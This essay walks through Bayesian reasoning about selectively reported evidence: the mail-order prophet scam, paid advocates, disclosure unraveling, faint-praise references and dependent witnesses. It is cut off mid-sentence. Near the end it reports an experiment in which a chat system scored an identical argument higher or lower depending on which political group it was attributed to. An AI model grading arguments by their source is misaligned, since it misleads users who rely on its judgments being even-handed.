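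These cases are few compared with the size of the market. In 2020 He and colleagues counted about 23 active Facebook groups on an average day, with 568 requests for reviews in each, or about 13,000 a day, although some were duplicates. Unless the market has shrunk greatly, the chance that any one bought review leads to a fine must be far below one in 1,000. Many of the sellers are hard for an American agency to reach. He and colleagues found trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China. Shein is based in Singapore and still paid, but a large, famous company has more to lose than a small seller that can close its shop and open another.

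News of enforcement can also make shoppers more suspicious of reviews before sellers become more honest. If reading about TruHeight raises your estimate of the share of supplements with fake reviews from 10% to 25%, the expected quality of a five-star supplement falls from 4.38 to 3.86.

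## An unknown forecaster with a perfect record

In the mail-order prophet scheme, a swindler can win your trust using only predictions that came true. He writes to 10,240 strangers about a share, telling half that its price will rise over the next month and half that it will fall. At the end of the month, he drops the 5,120 people who got the wrong prediction and repeats the process with the rest. After ten rounds, ten people have each received ten correct predictions in a row, and he offers to sell them the eleventh.

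Hans van Maanen, in *Letters from a clairvoyant*, traces the scheme to a short story by Antony Ferry that the Canadian magazine *Maclean's* published in 1954. Alfred Hitchcock's television series adapted it in 1957. In the best-known version, the mathematician John Allen Paulos imagined an adviser who starts with 32,000 letters, has 500 recipients left after six correct predictions, and charges each of them $500 for the seventh.

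Real cases are harder to find. *Predictions about the prediction scam* (Pun, Parsons and colleagues, 2008) noted that many old confidence tricks had moved to email but that this one was conspicuously absent. Swindlers of this type may therefore be rare, but how far someone with ten correct letters should trust the sender depends on how rare such swindlers are compared with people who can really see the future.

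### What the recipient should believe

Suppose you are one of the ten, and the sender is either a seer, who always knows what the price will do, or a swindler running the scheme. A seer's ten predictions would all be correct. A swindler sends ten correct predictions to only 10 of his 10,240 addressees, so the chance that you would be one of them is 1 in 1,024. The record therefore favours the seer, with a likelihood ratio of 1,024.

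Suppose that among people who send such letters, there are 100,000 swindlers for every seer, and that both write to equally many strangers. The posterior odds that the sender is a seer are 1,024 to 100,000, so your credence rises from 0.001% to about 1%. Seers should be very rare among the senders even if some exist, because anyone who always knew which shares would rise could get rich without charging strangers for advice.

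In Hitchcock's version of the story, an accountant takes $15,000 from his employer's safe to act on a prediction he has paid for. The share goes up, but the prophet is already in jail for fraud, and his last prediction was a guess. Each further correct prediction only doubles the odds, so it would take 17 correct letters to bring your credence above 50% and 20 to bring it to 91%. A swindler would need to start with more than a million people to be sure of having one left after 20 rounds. With a record that long, you should worry more about explanations that don't depend on luck, such as inside information, just as readers of the telepathy experiment had to consider deception.

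A swindler also has reason to stop early. Ten rounds take 20,460 letters, so at a dollar a letter he spends about $2,000 for each person left at the end. Paulos's adviser stops after six rounds and spends only $126 per person. Six correct predictions have a likelihood ratio of 64.

The record is evidence that the forecaster is a seer, even though a swindler sends his tenth letter only to people who have already had nine correct ones. A seer would send the tenth letter to everybody on his list, while a swindler would send it to one person in 512, so receiving it is itself evidence for the seer.

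The assumption that seers and swindlers write to the same number of people also matters. If a seer would write to only ten people, each seer produces ten people with a perfect record, and so does each swindler. Your credence that the writer is a seer is then one in 100,000 after ten correct letters. The first letter should have lowered your credence below that, because a letter to a stranger probably comes from somebody who writes to a great many strangers, and the correct predictions only bring it back up.

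### What an outsider should believe

The magician Derren Brown performed a version of the trick on British television in 2008. According to a review of the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg's book *How Not to Be Wrong*, Brown sent a woman five correct tips for five horse races. If each race had six runners, the chance of five correct tips by luck was 1 in 7,776, so she had strong evidence that he could predict races, but not nearly enough to make it probable.

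The viewers had almost no evidence that Brown could predict races. He had sent tips to thousands of people, and the programme would have featured whoever ended up with a perfect record. If somebody was certain to have one, the viewers would have seen a winner whether or not Brown could predict races, so their likelihood ratio was about 1. Readers of a sales page are in the same position when the seller picks out ten delighted customers. Richard Proctor makes this point in *Chance and Luck*, an older book about gambling, when he discusses people who believe that some men are always lucky. Their kind of evidence "must have been obtained, let events fall as they may".

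In an intermediate case, a reporter gets hold of the swindler's list, contacts up to a certain number of people on it, and tells you only that he found one with ten correct predictions. The more people he was prepared to contact, the weaker his discovery is as evidence.

| People the reporter was prepared to contact | Chance of finding a perfect record if the sender is a swindler | Likelihood ratio | Credence in a seer |
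|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 103 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9% | 11 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 1.6 | 0.0016% |
| 10,240 | 100% | 1 | 0.001% |

The recipient and the outsider can look at the same ten letters and reach different credences because they have different evidence. Once they share it, they should agree. Suppose that the reporter picks one winner at random and you are the one he picks. If the sender is a seer, all 10,240 people are winners, and the chance that the reporter picks you is 1 in 10,240. If the sender is a swindler, there are only ten winners, and your chance is 1 in 10. Being picked therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/1,024 for a seer over a swindler, which exactly cancels the evidence from your letters.

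In *Betting On Math*, an extract from his book, Ellenberg calls the swindler the Baltimore stockbroker. He points out that the con works by telling people something true from which they are likely to draw the wrong conclusion. He thinks the victim's mistake is "being surprised by this encounter with the improbable", because improbable things happen a lot. This is good advice for an outsider, but the recipient is right to be surprised, since he in particular was unlikely to receive a perfect run of predictions. His mistake is to forget that a real seer is much less likely than such a run.

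Investors often don't see the funds that failed. Ellenberg describes how companies incubate mutual funds, running them in-house for a while before opening them to the public. Suppose a company incubates ten funds, each with an independent 50% chance of beating the market in any year, and opens only a fund that has beaten it three years in a row. A fund chosen in advance has a 12.5% chance of such a record, but the chance that at least one of the ten has it is 74%. If a company with real skill would always have such a fund to show, the record has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 in favor of skill, compared with 8 for a fund chosen in advance.

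### A hearer who has never thought of the scheme

The recipient ended up at 1% because he had considered that the sender might be a swindler. *Is Bayesianism Susceptible to the Mail-Order Prophet Scam?*, a thread on LessWrong, asks what happens to somebody who has never heard of the trick. In its example, the swindler starts with 64 people, and the one left at the end has seen six correct predictions. The person who started the thread was not a Bayesian, and suspected that a strict Bayesian in this position would have to believe in the sender.

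Suppose a hearer thinks that anyone who sends predictions to strangers is either a seer or a crank who guesses, and that there are 99 cranks for every seer. A crank has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row. After ten correct predictions, the hearer's odds that the sender is a seer are 1,024 to 99, or about 91%.

Ten correct letters are just as unlikely from a crank as from a swindler. The recipient's mistake is to greatly underestimate how many people without foresight would write to him, because he doesn't know about the scheme that gives them a reason to.

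Two experiments tested how people respond to a perfect record. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, studied 378 students in Thailand and Singapore. Before each of five coin tosses, students could pay 10 tokens to open an envelope containing a prediction, or wait and open it free after the toss. The students supplied the coins and tossed them. The researchers had divided the predictions among the students so that some would see only correct ones.

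Among the 323 students who did not buy the first prediction, about 9% bought the next one after a correct prediction. After four correct predictions, 43% bought the fifth, although only 23 of all the students saw that many. Among students who saw both correct and incorrect predictions, 1% to 4% bought one.

Buying a prediction was not necessarily irrational, although the researchers considered the predictions transparently useless. Four correct predictions make the odds that the envelopes are always right 16 times as high. A student who had 300 tokens (the starting amount in Singapore) and planned to bet everything would gain on average by buying if his credence that the envelopes were always right was above about 3.4%. To reach that after four correct predictions, he needed a prior of about one in 450. That prior is far too high for the ability to foresee a coin toss, but perhaps not for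 the possibility that the experimenters had fixed the tosses. Students who bet less needed a higher prior.

Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024), in *When Transparency Fails*, repeated the experiment with 750 students and showed some of them in advance how the researchers split the predictions. After four correct predictions, 16% of the students who had seen this bought the fifth, compared with 36% of the others. Only 44 students in the whole experiment had four correct predictions, so this gap could be due to chance, but there was a similar gap after three (12% compared with 27%). Showing people how a perfect record can arise without skill seems to help them discount it.

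The explanation helped less when the 10 tokens went to a charity. After four correct predictions, 90% of the students who had not seen the explanation donated, compared with 45% of those who had. Powdthavee and colleagues suspect that donors hoped a good deed would make their luck last. Some students may have donated because they liked giving to charity, but that alone would not explain why donors also tended to bet in line with the predictions.

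### Replies to the objection

Many replies in the LessWrong thread objected that no sensible adult starts with 99 cranks for every seer. Nearly every stranger who writes to you about easy money is a fraud, and you can know this without knowing how any particular fraud works. If you think there are 100,000 frauds of some kind for every seer, and that they are as unlikely as the swindler to send you ten correct predictions, you will end up giving the stranger a 1% chance of being a seer, even if you have never heard of the swindler's scheme.

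This reply works for letters because people have a lot of experience with them. The person who started the thread objected that scientists often lack such experience, and gave the example of an astronomer in 1901. Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory of gravity. Astronomers had discovered Neptune by assuming that an unknown planet was disturbing a known one, so another unknown planet seemed a good explanation. The right explanation was general relativity, which nobody had thought of yet.

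The naive hearer could also reserve some probability for tricks he has not thought of. Suppose he gives 1% to a seer, 89% to a crank and 10% to an unknown trick. His credence in the seer after ten correct letters then depends on how likely he thinks an unknown trick is to produce them.

| Chance that an unknown trick would send this hearer ten correct letters | Credence in a seer | Credence in an unknown trick |
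|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 90% |
| 10% | 48% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,024 | 91% | 1% |

The reserve protects him only if he assumes that the unknown trick usually works on the person it targets. The actual scheme belongs in the last row because it fails with 1,023 of every 1,024 people, and he would need a far larger reserve to be safe from it. But a large reserve for tricks that always work would also stop him from ever believing a real seer. In the first row, his credence can't rise above about 9%, however many correct letters he gets.

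When he learns about the scheme, he could instead go back to his original prior, assign some probability to swindlers, and update on the ten letters again. If he decides that there are 100,000 swindlers for every seer, his credence falls from 91% to 1%, although no new letter has arrived. Several people in the thread thought a Bayesian should do this. But Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much probability a new hypothesis should get, or where new hypotheses come from. One participant, ChristianKl, accepted that Bayesianism has no rules for what the priors should be, only for how to proceed from them.

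The blogger nostalgebraist (2017) considers this a serious problem for the view that all reasoning should ideally be Bayesian. He argues that a framework with a complete list of hypotheses is a bad model for the problems people care about, and that even writing most of them down in the required form is impractical. Some defenders reply that an ideal reasoner would have every hypothesis from the start and that people can only approximate this. That reply preserves the ideal but doesn't help the recipient think of the scheme.

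Another reply is to look for an easy test. One participant suggested searching online for other people who had received similar letters. Suppose there is a 50% chance of finding a complaint if the sender is a swindler and a 1% chance if he is a seer. A complaint would lower a 1% credence that he is a seer to 0.02%, while finding none would raise it to only 2%. You don't need to know how the trick works to do the search, but it depends on other people having written about it. Those who received a wrong prediction may have thrown the letter away, and in Ferry's story most of the people who lost money are too embarrassed to come forward.

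You could also ask the sender for a prediction that is harder to get right by chance. If he must name the exact closing price out of 1,000 plausible ones, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 and raises your credence from 1% to 91%. To run the scheme with such predictions, the swindler would need 1,000 times as many people for each round. But the 91% is right only if seers and swindlers are the only possibilities. A sender who can push the price of a rarely traded share to any level he likes will also pass this test, and a hearer who has not considered this will again be too confident that he has found a seer.

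## A paid advocate and a lukewarm recommendation letter

The mail-order prophet's victims saw only predictions that came true. An advocate can mislead people in the same way with ordinary facts. In an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, two sealed boxes are up for auction, and exactly one of them contains a diamond. Boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp, and there are other signs like this, none of them certain. A clever arguer offers to speak for whichever owner pays him more, and the owner of box B pays more. The arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet. Above it he lists every sign that favours box B and leaves out every sign that favours box A. Then he reads the sheet to you.

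Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) considers what you should believe if you can't inspect the boxes and the law forbids the arguer to lie. The blue stamp is there, and it does favour a diamond. But if you updated on each sign as if you had found it yourself, the arguer could make you believe anything, given enough signs to choose from. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* uses the term for any evidence that somebody selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

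### Three heads out of ten

Yudkowsky used a coin to show why the selection matters. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and you think the two are equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and tells you truthfully that the 4th, 6th and 9th tosses were heads. Your credence that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker decided what to report. The first and last rows of this table are cases Zack Davis worked out in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019).

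| How the speaker decides what to report | Likelihood ratio | Credence that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports tosses 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show | 8 | 89% |
| Reports three heads, picked at random, if there are at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
| Reports every head and no tails | 1/16 | 6% |

In the first row, the report is as good as seeing the three tosses yourself, and each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads. In the last row, the other seven tosses must have been tails, because he would have mentioned any other heads. In the middle row, the advocate has time for only three points. He can find three heads 99.7% of the time if the coin favours heads and 70% of the time if it favours tails, so you learn very little when he does.

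Davis stresses that hearers are never misled if they know the speaker's rule, but can be badly misled if they are wrong about it. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will produce about 100 tails in 10,000 tosses. If a reporter truthfully tells you about only those 100 tosses, and you think she picked them without looking at how they landed, you will be practically certain that the coin nearly always lands tails.

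Social pressure can make testimony selective even when no speaker has bad intentions. Davis imagines a town where people punish anyone who reports more than one fact that suits the rival party for every three that suit their own. Honest residents stay within the limit, and a visitor who takes their reports at face value will conclude that the facts favour the local party by three to one, although they are evenly balanced. Davis concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind" and recommends that speakers tell hearers which rule they are following.

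### Why your credence falls when he stops

You can treat the clever arguer's speech like the coin tosses. Suppose each of ten signs has a two-thirds chance of pointing to the box with the diamond. The arguer reads out every sign that points to box B, one at a time. The table shows your credence in box B after each number of signs, depending on whether he might still have more to say.

| Signs he has listed | Credence in box B while he may have more | Credence in box B if he stops there |
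|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 59% | 6% |
| 5 | 81% | 50% |
| 6 | 91% | 80% |
| 7 | 97% | 94% |

Each new sign raises your credence because it rules out the possibility that he had run out. When he stops, you learn that all the remaining signs point to box A, and your credence falls. After five signs, for example, there is a 24% chance that he will stop, which would lower your credence to 50%, and a 76% chance that he will go on, which would raise it to 91%. These average to 81%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

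Readers discussing *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* disagreed about when to discount a hired arguer's case. One thought you should lower your credence as soon as he begins, to make up for the one-sided evidence to come. Another replied, correctly, that if lightning killed him just after he announced which box he was arguing for, you would have almost no reason to move from 50%. Yudkowsky added that credence rises steadily while the arguer talks and drops sharply when he says "Therefore".

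In practice your credence often drops earlier, because most advocates begin with their best points. If the first point is weak, you can already guess that nothing better will follow.

Courts deal with this problem by hearing two advocates. In theory, one side or the other has a motive to present each piece of evidence, so the court sees all of it. With the ten signs, two arguers who each list everything in their favour would tell you as much as a neutral inspector. But if time limits let each arguer mention only three signs, and both mention three, your credence stays at exactly 50%, because this is equally likely whichever box has the diamond. Both would manage three about 70% of the time. Yudkowsky also warned that two opposed sides work less well on questions with more than two possible answers.

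He cautioned against using selection as an excuse to ignore evidence you dislike. If you already know all ten signs, an arguer who recites four of them gives you no reason to expect others, but the four are still evidence. The discount applies when you hear only one side of an unfamiliar case. He added that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. A reader objected that poor arguments for creationism don't show that evolution is true, and that a theory should be judged by its own predictions. A poor case is evidence against a claim only to the extent that its advocates would have found a better one if the claim were true. That seems likely of creationists, who have had a long time to look.

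### Whether an advocate is any evidence at all

The arguer chose his conclusion before he looked at the signs, so you can learn only which owner paid him. That might be slight evidence, because owners who expect a strong case may bid more. But owners who are worried about their boxes may also bid more, so you should leave your credence at 50% unless you know which is more common.

A paid advocate would have argued for any conclusion, but a convincing case from him is still some evidence, because it is usually harder to make a convincing case for something false. The strength of that evidence depends on what it takes to convince you. If three signs are enough, he will convince you 99.7% of the time when he is right and 70% of the time when he is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. If you need seven, the figures are 56% and 2%, and the ratio is 28. A hearer who finds that advocates can easily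 convince him of false things should raise his standard.

The reply fails when there are enough signs to choose from. With 1,000 signs instead of ten, about 333 would point to the wrong box. The arguer could then find seven signs for a box whether or not it was the right one, just as a seller with 10,000 customers can find ten delighted ones for a sales page.

### Unraveling

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that sellers should be unable to hide bad news by staying silent. It assumes that sellers know how good their product is and can prove it, but can't lie about it. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, with each level equally common, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If they assume a silent seller's product is average, they will pay 3 for it. Sellers of 4s and 5s will then do better by disclosing, so the products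 of silent sellers will be worse than buyers assumed. Buyers who realise this will pay less, and the reasoning repeats.

| Products that buyers think silent sellers have | Price buyers pay a silent seller | Who now gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 3 | Sellers of 4s and 5s |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2 | Sellers of 3s |
| 1 or 2 | 1.5 | Sellers of 2s |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Through this process, called unraveling, buyers come to assume the worst of any silent seller, and every seller except the one with the worst product discloses.

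The argument holds only if disclosure is free. If it costs 0.6, a seller with a 2 would net 1.4 by disclosing, less than the 1.5 he can get by keeping quiet, so the process stops there. Buyers must also be sure that the seller knows his product's quality. If one seller in five doesn't know, the sellers of 1s and 2s can pass for those who have nothing to disclose, and buyers should value a silent seller's product at about 2.1.

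The argument also needs buyers who draw the right inference. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player had private information and could disclose it to another or withhold it. Informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected the other players to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they had repeated feedback.

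In the example with five quality levels, this means a seller can profit from silence. If buyers pay a silent seller 2.5, sellers of quality 1 and 2 will stay silent, and buyers will overpay by one unit on average. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, argues that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". But a buyer who always assumes the worst will also be wrong in this market, because he will value the silent sellers' products at 1 when they are worth 1.5 on average. How much you can learn from silence depends on how sceptical the speaker thinks his audience is.

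### Demski's objection

So far the hearer could list the rules a speaker might follow and work out what the speaker would say under each. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), the AI researcher Abram Demski raises a mathematical difficulty for the Bayesian treatment of selected evidence when there is no limit on what the speaker might say.

You might trust a speaker to say only true things without knowing how he chooses them. He might be working through the theorems of arithmetic one by one. If you suppose that he is, you should already be certain of every sentence he will eventually assert and give credence 0 to every sentence he will eventually deny. Your credences would then separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which logicians have proved no computer program can do. So if a program could calculate your credences, you have to rule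 out such speakers in advance, doubt their honesty, or accept incoherent credences.

Even if one of your hypotheses describes the speaker perfectly, you need to know why he made a claim to update on it correctly. In the worst case, that reason depends on everything he will ever say.

The difficulty doesn't arise with the diamond, because ten signs allow only a limited number of speeches. Demski is arguing against the orthodox Bayesian view that an ideal reasoner could handle any selected evidence by updating on the fact that the speaker chose to say it. Ordinary listeners only need a rough idea of what this speaker would have said if the facts had been different, and they often have one.

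### The letter

A university is considering an applicant for a mathematics course, and in the reference his teacher writes only that he is polite and punctual. Both are good qualities, yet most readers would think less of him. Suppose you start with a 50% credence that he is a strong candidate. The following rates are illustrative.

| Who wrote the letter | Chance of this letter for a strong candidate | Chance of this letter for a weak candidate | Credence that he is strong |
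|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher who knows him well | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| You can't tell whether the referee knows him | 27.5% | 60% | 31% |
| Someone who barely knows him | 50% | 60% | 45% |

A teacher who knew the applicant was good at mathematics would nearly always mention it, so if she writes only about his manners, that is strong evidence that he isn't. A referee who barely knows him would write much the same letter for anyone. If you first assume the referee is his teacher and then learn that she met him twice, your credence that he is good at mathematics should recover from 8% to 45%, because her ignorance explains away the omission.

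How much a referee's praise should raise your credence also depends on how often she gives it. If she writes glowing letters for 99% of strong candidates and 90% of weak ones, and you start out 50% confident that a candidate is strong, a glowing letter should raise your credence only to 52%. A letter without the praise should lower it to 9%.

The omission can also count in the candidate's favour if the referee likes to find fault. Suppose a harsh referee would criticise the mathematics of 80% of weak candidates and, unfairly, of 10% of strong ones. If he doesn't mention mathematics, your credence that the candidate is strong rises from 50% to 82%.

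### Experiments on faint praise

*Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) tested how people react to a lukewarm recommendation letter. In the study, 95 Cardiff University students read a fictional application from James Driver to study mathematics at Newcastle. They rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, both before and after reading a reference. The weak reference stated that James was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". For one group it came from his mathematics teacher, and for another it came from a personal tutor who met him once a term. A third group first read a strong reference from the teacher, praising James's ability to analyse proofs, and then read the weak one.

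The teacher's weak reference lowered James's rating when it came alone, while the tutor's had no reliable effect. When the weak reference followed the strong one, which had brought his rating to 77.5, it raised the rating slightly further. This counts against the idea that people simply average the strength of everything they have read, because a weak point should then lower the rating most after a strong one.

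Harris and colleagues explain the effect with the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers should be as informative as the situation requires. They also use the idea of epistemic closure, the degree to which a source would include every relevant fact. A railway timetable is almost completely closed, so if Oxford isn't on it, you can be confident the train doesn't stop there. The teacher's letter is fairly closed on mathematics, unlike the tutor's.

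To test this explanation, the researchers asked participants how likely the referee was to praise James's mathematics, criticise it or not mention it, first if James was good at mathematics and then if he was not. Faint praise should lower participants' ratings only if they think the referee is more likely to leave out mathematics when James is bad at it. Of the 62 participants who read only the weak reference, four did not think this, and none of them lowered their rating. That fits the explanation, but four people are too few to test it properly.

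The researchers also used each participant's answers to predict their final rating, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the actual ratings. Almost any theory would predict some correlation, because each prediction started from the participant's own first rating. The comparison between the teacher and the tutor is better evidence, although that difference was only just significant. *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) presents the account as a general framework for when faint praise should backfire.

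### Weak evidence that backfires

Jurors can react to a prosecutor as readers react to the teacher. If the prosecutor calls only one witness, with circumstantial evidence, they may become less convinced that the defendant is guilty. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. Barnett, Griffiths, and Hawkins, in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (2022), argue that it should happen only when hearers expect the speaker to present the strongest evidence available.

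They tested this with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, but the judge can't. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. Each contestant may show the judge one stick. The 723 participants whose answers were analysed first looked at an example set and said which stick each contestant would show. They then acted as the judge and gave a rating from 0 to 100 after seeing a single stick.

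The important case was a stick only one inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer". The 485 participants who had expected contestants to show their strongest stick moved against the contestant, averaging 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other 238 averaged 50.1.

A rough calculation suggests that the first group should have moved much further. Suppose the lengths are whole inches, all equally likely. If the contestant picked a stick at random and it was six inches long, the chance that the average is above five inches would be 54%. If he always shows his longest stick, a six-inch stick means that none of the others is longer, and the chance falls below 3%. Participants may have allowed for contestants who choose badly or hold something back. Even so, their caution resembles that of the receivers in Jin, Luca and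 Martin's game, who inferred too little from silence.

The experiment shows that people's expectations about a speaker correlate with how they respond to weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the expectations cause the response. Barnett and colleagues did not assign expectations at random, and they acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in attention or motivation, though they screened out inattentive participants. They also asked participants about the contestants' choices before having them act as judges, which may have prompted some to think about strategy. Their model fitted the ratings better than models without social reasoning, but its lead over the best of these was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

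A speaker who expects this reaction may avoid his strongest point, or admit a weakness, to look neutral. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Michele Loi (2026) notes that a claim against a source's apparent interest can be more credible than one that serves it, as when a conservative policy institute argues for a carbon tax. But Loi also cites a guide to persuasion that recommends admitting a weakness first, because audiences take it as a sign of honesty. A concession is strong evidence of honesty only if it harms the speaker in a way that a manipulator would not accept.

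### Arguments the hearer can check

The source's identity has mattered so much because the hearer could not check the claim. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky describes Arthur, who hears a surprising statement about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and judges it 90% probable. When Charles, a teenage delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes, makes an equally surprising statement, Arthur judges it 10% probable. Neither gives any reasons, so Arthur can judge their claims only by who is speaking. David, however, supports a surprising claim about physics with a detailed argument and references, which Arthur can examine.

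One fact screens off another if, once you know the first, the second tells you nothing more. Once Arthur has fully checked an argument, it screens off the authority of whoever gave it to him. If he has checked it imperfectly, the speaker's authority still matters somewhat. Suppose Barry and Charles both present arguments for their claims about rocks, and an argument passes Arthur's check 99% of the time if the claim is true and 1% if it is false. When both arguments pass, his credence rises to 99.9% for Barry's claim and 92% for Charles's, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 percentage points to about 8. With a check that is wrong only one time in 1,000, the gap would be less than one point.

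The source matters more when the hearer knows little about the subject. A skilled deceiver can build an argument with a flaw that Arthur won't notice, so the 1% chance that a bad argument passes his check might be 30% when it comes from an expert with something to sell. Passing the check is then much weaker evidence, and Arthur has to consider motives again.

Loi draws a similar line between testimony, where it matters who is speaking and what they stand to lose by making the claim, and claims that people can inspect directly, where it should not. The paper is mainly about AI systems, which don't always keep the two apart. In an experiment Loi describes, chat systems rated the strength of short written arguments, with the same text attributed to different organisations. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy an average of 0.64 out of 1 when it was attributed to the College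 Republicans, and 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. A reader could reasonably doubt that CODEPINK wrote it, but that has no bearing on how good the argument is.

Even if you confirm every sign an advocate gives you, such as that box B has a blue stamp and box A is shiny, you still won't know which signs the advocate left out. One more sign could reverse the conclusion, so to make the arguer irrelevant, you would have to look for the missing signs yourself. A mathematical proof doesn't have this problem. If every step is valid, no further fact can make the conclusion false, so it doesn't matter whether the person who gave you the proof was paid to find it.

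## Several witnesses who agree

Few claims come with a proof you can check, but you can often ask a second person. Suppose, for illustration, that a van hits a cyclist at a junction and your prior that the van driver ran a red light is 10%. You ask every bystander whether he did, and each answers yes or no. Each has an 80% chance of saying yes if the driver ran the light and a 20% chance if he didn't.

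Each bystander gives the wrong answer one time in five, so one yes has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises your credence to 31%. If the bystanders are independent of each other, you can multiply their ratios. Two yeses have a combined ratio of 16 and raise your credence to 64%, and three have a ratio of 64 and raise it to 88%. A no has a ratio of 1/4, so it cancels out one yes.

### Independence given the truth

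Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the reports are independent given the truth. This means that if you already knew whether the driver ran the light, one bystander's answer would tell you nothing about what another will say. For two reports, E₁ and E₂, the condition is:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

P(E₁ and E₂ | ¬H) = P(E₁ | ¬H) × P(E₂ | ¬H)

While you don't know the truth, one answer should change what you expect from the next. Before you ask anyone, the chance that a given bystander will say yes is 26%. After another has said yes, it is 38%, because the driver is now more likely to have run the light. In Bovens and Hartmann's *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, an independent source responds only to the fact it reports on, not to what other sources say.

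Copying breaks this condition. One bystander may have shouted "He ran the light!" while the others were looking at their phones, and they now repeat what he said. Collusion breaks it too, for example if the bystanders are the cyclist's friends and agreed on a story. So does a shared error. Low sun may have made the signal look red to everybody on that side of the road, even though they are all honest and have never spoken to each other. In all these cases, if the driver is innocent and one bystander accuses him, the others are more likely to accuse him too.

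Collusion can make two accusations weaker evidence than one. Suppose you are 50% sure that a shop manager stole some money, and he has two assistants. If he is guilty, there is a 20% chance that both accuse him and an 80% chance that only one does, with either assistant equally likely to be the accuser. If he is innocent, there is a 40% chance that they have agreed to frame him, in which case both accuse him, and otherwise neither does. Each assistant therefore accuses him 60% of the time if he is guilty and 40% if he is innocent. An accusation from one assistant, before you have heard from the other, raises your credence in his guilt to 60%. Learning that the other also accuses him lowers it to 33%.

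In a corroboration paradox, two pieces of evidence each support a claim but don't corroborate each other. *The corroboration paradox* (2013) examines the philosopher John Pollock's view that you may assume corroboration unless you have a reason not to, because such cases are so improbable.

### An expert who would agree anyway

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. Counting how many other experts support each of them seems sensible, but he showed that the extra supporters may add nothing. Suppose an expert X asserts H and another expert, Y, agrees. The likelihood ratio for both reports is X's own ratio multiplied by

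P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is false)

If Y is a guru's disciple who believes whatever the guru says, he will agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 40% of the time, provided he does so equally often in both cases. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A thousand of them add no evidence to the guru's own testimony, and a rumour becomes no more credible when another person passes it on uncritically.

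The next table gives X the same rates as a bystander at the junction.

| How Y forms an opinion | Y agrees if X is right | Y agrees if X is wrong | Ratio for Y's agreement | Ratio for X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows X | 100% | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| Follows X 40% of the time, regardless of the truth | 40% | 40% | 1 | 4 |
| Checks X's reasoning and catches half of the mistakes | 100% | 50% | 2 | 8 |
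| Works independently | 80% | 20% | 4 | 16 |

Y can therefore add something even after hearing X's opinion, if he would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong.

Experts' judgments can also depend on each other when the experts have never met. In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and one woman, Dawn, who tells it from the chicken's head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. If the millions say that a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, you should be 50% sure that it is male. Everyone who uses the strut method was bound to give the same answer, so their answers together carry no more weight than one.

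*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion might count because he may have chosen carefully whom to follow. Barnett discusses Jennifer Lackey's version of this argument, using the example of Chad, a student who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad copied Beth only after satisfying himself that she was good at logic, his answer is evidence that she is. Barnett replies that the evidence comes from Chad's good opinion of Beth. If you already knew that he trusted her and would copy her, seeing the same answer on his paper would give you no further evidence. This seems right, and it is consistent with Goldman's formula, because what you already know about Chad affects both probabilities.

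Pollock suggested to Goldman that you should treat experts as independent unless you have evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have often learned from the same person. He added that he would not trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists outnumbered the scientists, because he thought creationists depended more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

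### Why more agreement can become a bad sign

Usually you can't be sure whether witnesses are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all the bystanders at the junction are repeating what one person said, and that this person has the same 80% and 20% rates as the rest. The likelihood ratio when all n of them say yes is then

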